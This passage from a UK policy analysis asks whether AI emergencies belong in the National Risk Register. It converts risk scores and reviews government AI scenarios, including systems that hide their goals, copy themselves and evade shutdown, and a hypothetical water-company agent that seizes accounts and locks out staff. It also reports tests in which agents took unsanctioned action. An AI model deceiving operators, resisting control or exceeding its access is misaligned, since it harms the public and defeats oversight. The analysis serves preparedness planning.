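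MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* avoids this problem by asking about catastrophe directly. Its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. This result is more pessimistic than the Australian one, though the two groups may have meant different things by "catastrophic".

The severity scores also need care. Harm rated "moderate" in Australia, at 9 to 40 deaths, would score 2 in the UK, where "moderate" is a 3 and starts at 41 deaths. Matching the two scales by name would give an error of about a factor of five. The researchers also described the harm from dangerous capabilities as an annual toll, while the UK scores a single event. Deaths spread over a year of small incidents would look more like a chronic risk. On the other hand, Australia has well under half the UK's population, so a threat that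 killed the same share of people would cause more deaths in the UK.

The time periods differ too. Good Ancestors used five years for every threat, but the UK uses two for malicious acts. Loss of control is closer to an accident, so its five-year figure can stand. Access to dangerous capabilities depends on someone choosing to attack, so it needs converting. If the underlying yearly rate is constant, the chance over two years (P₂) follows from the chance over five (P₅):

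P₂ = 1 − (1 − P₅)^(2/5)

A 40% chance over five years becomes about 18% over two years (1 − 0.6^0.4), and a 50% chance becomes about 24%. Both are below 25%, where the top band starts, so the UK likelihood score falls from 5 to 4. Open-weight misuse has a chance of 55% or more over five years, which becomes at least 27% over two, so it narrowly keeps its score of 5. These scores still use the low threshold of moderate harm.

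A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for a technology that improves this quickly. If the rate instead doubled every year, the same 40–50% chance over five years would mean only about 5–6% in the first two years, close to the border between scores of 3 and 4, but 33–42% in the last two, which is a clear 5. Officials could correctly give the threat a low score now and a high one three years later, as long as they reassessed it often enough.

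## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

Both sides accept that AI can make emergencies worse. They disagree about whether officials can score an AI emergency, whether existing plans cover one, whether assessments can keep pace with the technology, and whether an entry in the register would leave anyone better prepared.

### Can officials score an AI emergency?

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five plausible scenarios in detail but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Officials wrote it so that policymakers could test their plans against the same set of futures. The office started from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure and controllable it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces, and how far countries cooperate. It scored each from 1 to 5 for the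 year 2030 and combined the scores to form the scenarios.

The table gives the two scores most relevant to emergencies. A higher security score means safer systems, and even a capability score of 1 means AI well ahead of mid-2026 models.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Control over AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails |
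| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control, and rogue systems cause service outages |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended, after dangerous incidents led to better safety work |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals, resists control and runs critical systems |

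Each of the five Government Office for Science scenarios describes a whole world, including its job market and its arms races. The register's scenarios are events, such as malware getting into one water company and causing a supply failure that takes months to fix. An analyst can estimate the chance of that happening at least once in two years, but can't sensibly do the same for "Open Frontier". The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so the five can't be treated as alternatives whose probabilities add up to 100%. It also left out any action by the UK government, so a probability would apply only if ministers did nothing. More generally, it argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty.

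That is the best argument against a score, but parts of it also apply to risks that officials do score. For instance, the pandemic scenario also leaves out government measures. A lack of past cases doesn't rule out an estimate either. On the 2026 matrix, the UK government gave a nuclear miscalculation between other countries a likelihood of 1–5%, although no country has ever used nuclear weapons by mistake.

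The Open Frontier scenario also contains an event of about the right size for the register. Operators lose control of an AI system through sabotage, a chain of failures among several agents, or misalignment (the system pursues goals its developers did not intend). The system then runs many copies of itself, gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down. To turn this into a register scenario, officials would need to specify which services fail and for how long, such as card payments for four days. This future has the lowest capability score of the five, so such an emergency wouldn't require AI that outperforms human experts at everything.

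Take-Off would be much harder to score. In that story, the system's deception works and the fixes seem to succeed, so officials would be estimating the chance of something they might not notice until it was too late.

The critics are therefore right that an AI emergency can be described as a discrete event, as Jarvis's answer about the internal AI risk register had already suggested. It is less clear that an estimate of its likelihood would mean much, given how widely the experts in the Australian study disagreed. The government could test this by giving the same written scenario to several independent panels. The likelihood bands are wide, so panels with any understanding of the risk should choose the same band or adjacent ones. If their estimates were three bands apart, officials could still publish the scenario and its impact without a likelihood. They appear to do something similar for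 a conventional attack on the UK mainland, which has a description in the register but no number in the guide's matrix.

### Do plans for common consequences cover AI?

The government's strongest argument is that it plans for shared consequences whatever their cause, and this argument doesn't depend on probabilities. The UK government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for any emergency. The register has long treated some consequences separately from their causes. The Record reported that in 2023 officials rated cyber attacks on infrastructure as moderate but a total failure of the electricity transmission system as catastrophic, whatever caused it.

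If criminals broke into a water company's control systems and shut down the supply, the response needed would be the same whether or not they used AI. Hospitals, schools and care homes would need tankers or bottled water. The UK government warns that an outage that affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks could overwhelm the standard response, and that officials might consider evacuating people.

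Evidence from real attacks also favours the government here. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new. Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

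A plan that works when one company is attacked could still fail when several are attacked at once. A water company that expects to borrow tankers from its neighbours will struggle if they are hit in the same week. That calls for more tankers and a scenario with several victims, rather than a separate kind of plan. Utilities already seem to be moving in this direction. Idle (2026), in *Cyber attacks are ‘unavoidable’… how do utilities cope?*, reported that senior leaders in water and energy no longer thought it realistic to prevent every major attack and were putting more effort into recovery.

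Now suppose the water company's own AI agent, which manages its computer network, starts acting against its operators' wishes. It creates new accounts, copies passwords to an outside server and blocks the staff who try to stop it. Customers need the same tankers, but the technical response is different. The agent's activity may look legitimate because the company gave it access. The model may run in a cloud provider's data centre abroad, where the company can't switch it off. Shutting down the model altogether could also cut off hospitals and banks that rely on it.

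Responsibility is also harder to settle. In a criminal attack, the police look for the attackers while the NCSC helps the victim. Here there may be no criminal to catch. The water company chose to use the agent, a developer trained it, and a third firm may be running it, so each could reasonably expect another to act first.

This case is less speculative than it was when the government published the 2023 register. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in July 2026, AI agents in one of the AI Security Institute's own cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so ordinary security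 could have stopped many of them. None of these incidents was close to a national emergency, but they show that agents can take harmful action nobody asked for.

Planning for common consequences therefore covers most of what the public would need in either case, but not finding and stopping a system that its own operators can't control. The October warning about AI agents suggests that the government accepts that this gap exists.

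An exercise would be a good test of how large the gap is. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) described a programme of one large national exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. Officials could simulate the same water outage twice, caused once by criminals and once by an AI agent, and note where the responders got stuck. If one plan worked for both, the case for a separate entry would be much weaker.

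### Can the assessments keep pace?

In April 2026 an AI model took over the AI Security Institute's small test network, The Last Ones, for the first time. The network simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of industrial equipment a water company uses. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result is little evidence of its skill with the equipment itself. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later cleared every simulation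 the institute then had.

The institute built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. By 1 December two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

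These tests don't show that a member of the public could use the models to shut down a water company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A water company with good monitoring might catch an attacker that got through Zero Energy. The tests are stronger evidence that the models are improving quickly, because eight months earlier the best model had failed most of its attempts on a much easier network.

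The institute also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, judged by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

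2^(t/d)

Over the register's two-year window for malicious acts, a doubling time of eight months gives an eightfold increase, and a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about a 34-fold increase. Over the roughly four years between the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 and the latest date for its replacement, the increases are 64-fold and nearly 1,200-fold. The last figure is not a forecast, since the institute's tasks are narrow and the trend may not continue. But even the slower rate would leave a four-year-old assessment badly out of date.

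The government can reply that this is why it moved to a dynamic process and chose a window of only two years for malicious threats, which change quickly. If officials had published a separate AI entry in July 2026, it too would have been out of date by December, whereas a cyber entry with a good owner might be revised within weeks.

That defence is strong for the classified assessment but weaker for the public register, whose last three editions came about a year and a half apart. The register's scores for the new cyber attacks date from July. In November, *Cyber chief* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), carried a warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period the register covers. This doesn't contradict a likelihood of 5–25%, because attempted attacks are far more common than the reasonable worst case. But the NCSC went further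 in December. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations", and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the NCSC wanted organisations to reassess their resilience now. A water company reading the register can't tell whether officials have reassessed the relevant score too.

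The defence fails for the Chronic Risks Analysis because risk owners must now consider chronic risks and are referred to that document. Someone reassessing the risk of an attack on a water company would therefore start from an AI entry that predates all of these results. A faster update looks practical, because the Government Office for Science, which helped design the method for the analysis, published a first set of AI scenarios in April 2025 and replaced them 14 months later with an entirely rewritten evidence base.

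Printing the date of the last review beside each score would be a simple way to check the dynamic process. Readers could then see how long officials took to reconsider the cyber risks after the December results, even if the scores stayed the same.

### Does a listing improve preparedness?

An entry can bring resources. For each catastrophic risk, the UK government has written an internal plan that sets out when the Cabinet Office should take over the response, and a board of officials reviews preparations for several of these risks. A listed risk becomes a priority for national exercises if its assessed impact rises substantially. An AI emergency that isn't on the list doesn't automatically trigger any of this. An AI entry with a moderate score wouldn't get all of it, but a department would be responsible for the risk.

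The history of pandemic planning is the best evidence against relying on a list. Pandemics had been in the register since its first edition in 2008, and influenza was usually near the top. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had still prepared for the wrong pandemic. It had planned for a single influenza scenario and paid too little attention to stopping a disease from spreading, as opposed to coping with the illness and deaths it caused.

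The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. It said officials should assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider how long-term and short-term risks interact, and take account of what the country can do in an emergency. This partly supports both sides on AI. Using more scenarios would make it easier to include an AI emergency, but the Inquiry's criticism also suggests that adding just one AI scenario might not achieve much.

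The government responded in January 2025 and reported its progress that July. It promised to start reviewing the method behind the classified assessment in late 2025, to consider how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. It had set up five groups of outside experts to challenge the assessments and planned three more. It also counted the Chronic Risks Analysis as part of its response. It had begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to assess the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them.

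A year later, the Cabinet Office still described the register as setting out "a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk". Pandemic planning has become broader, but the single scenario the Inquiry criticised remains the standard format. An AI entry in that format could repeat the mistake made with influenza. If officials chose an AI-assisted cyber attack as the scenario, companies might prepare for criminals and neglect their own AI agents, while a rogue-agent scenario could have the opposite effect. Two or three short scenarios would probably be safer than a single detailed one, and the engineering pilot may suit AI better still, because it starts with what responders can do.

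Nobody can know how Britain would have coped with Covid-19 if the register had never mentioned pandemics, so the Inquiry can't settle how much a listing helps. The 2026 edition offers a better test because it gave cyber attacks on water infrastructure their own entry in July. By 2028 researchers could compare changes at water companies with changes in a sector that gained no new entry. The comparison would be rough, since the NCSC is warning every sector and water companies may also be reacting to reported attacks on their industry. But if water companies' plans had barely changed, it would be hard to argue that an AI entry would do much more.
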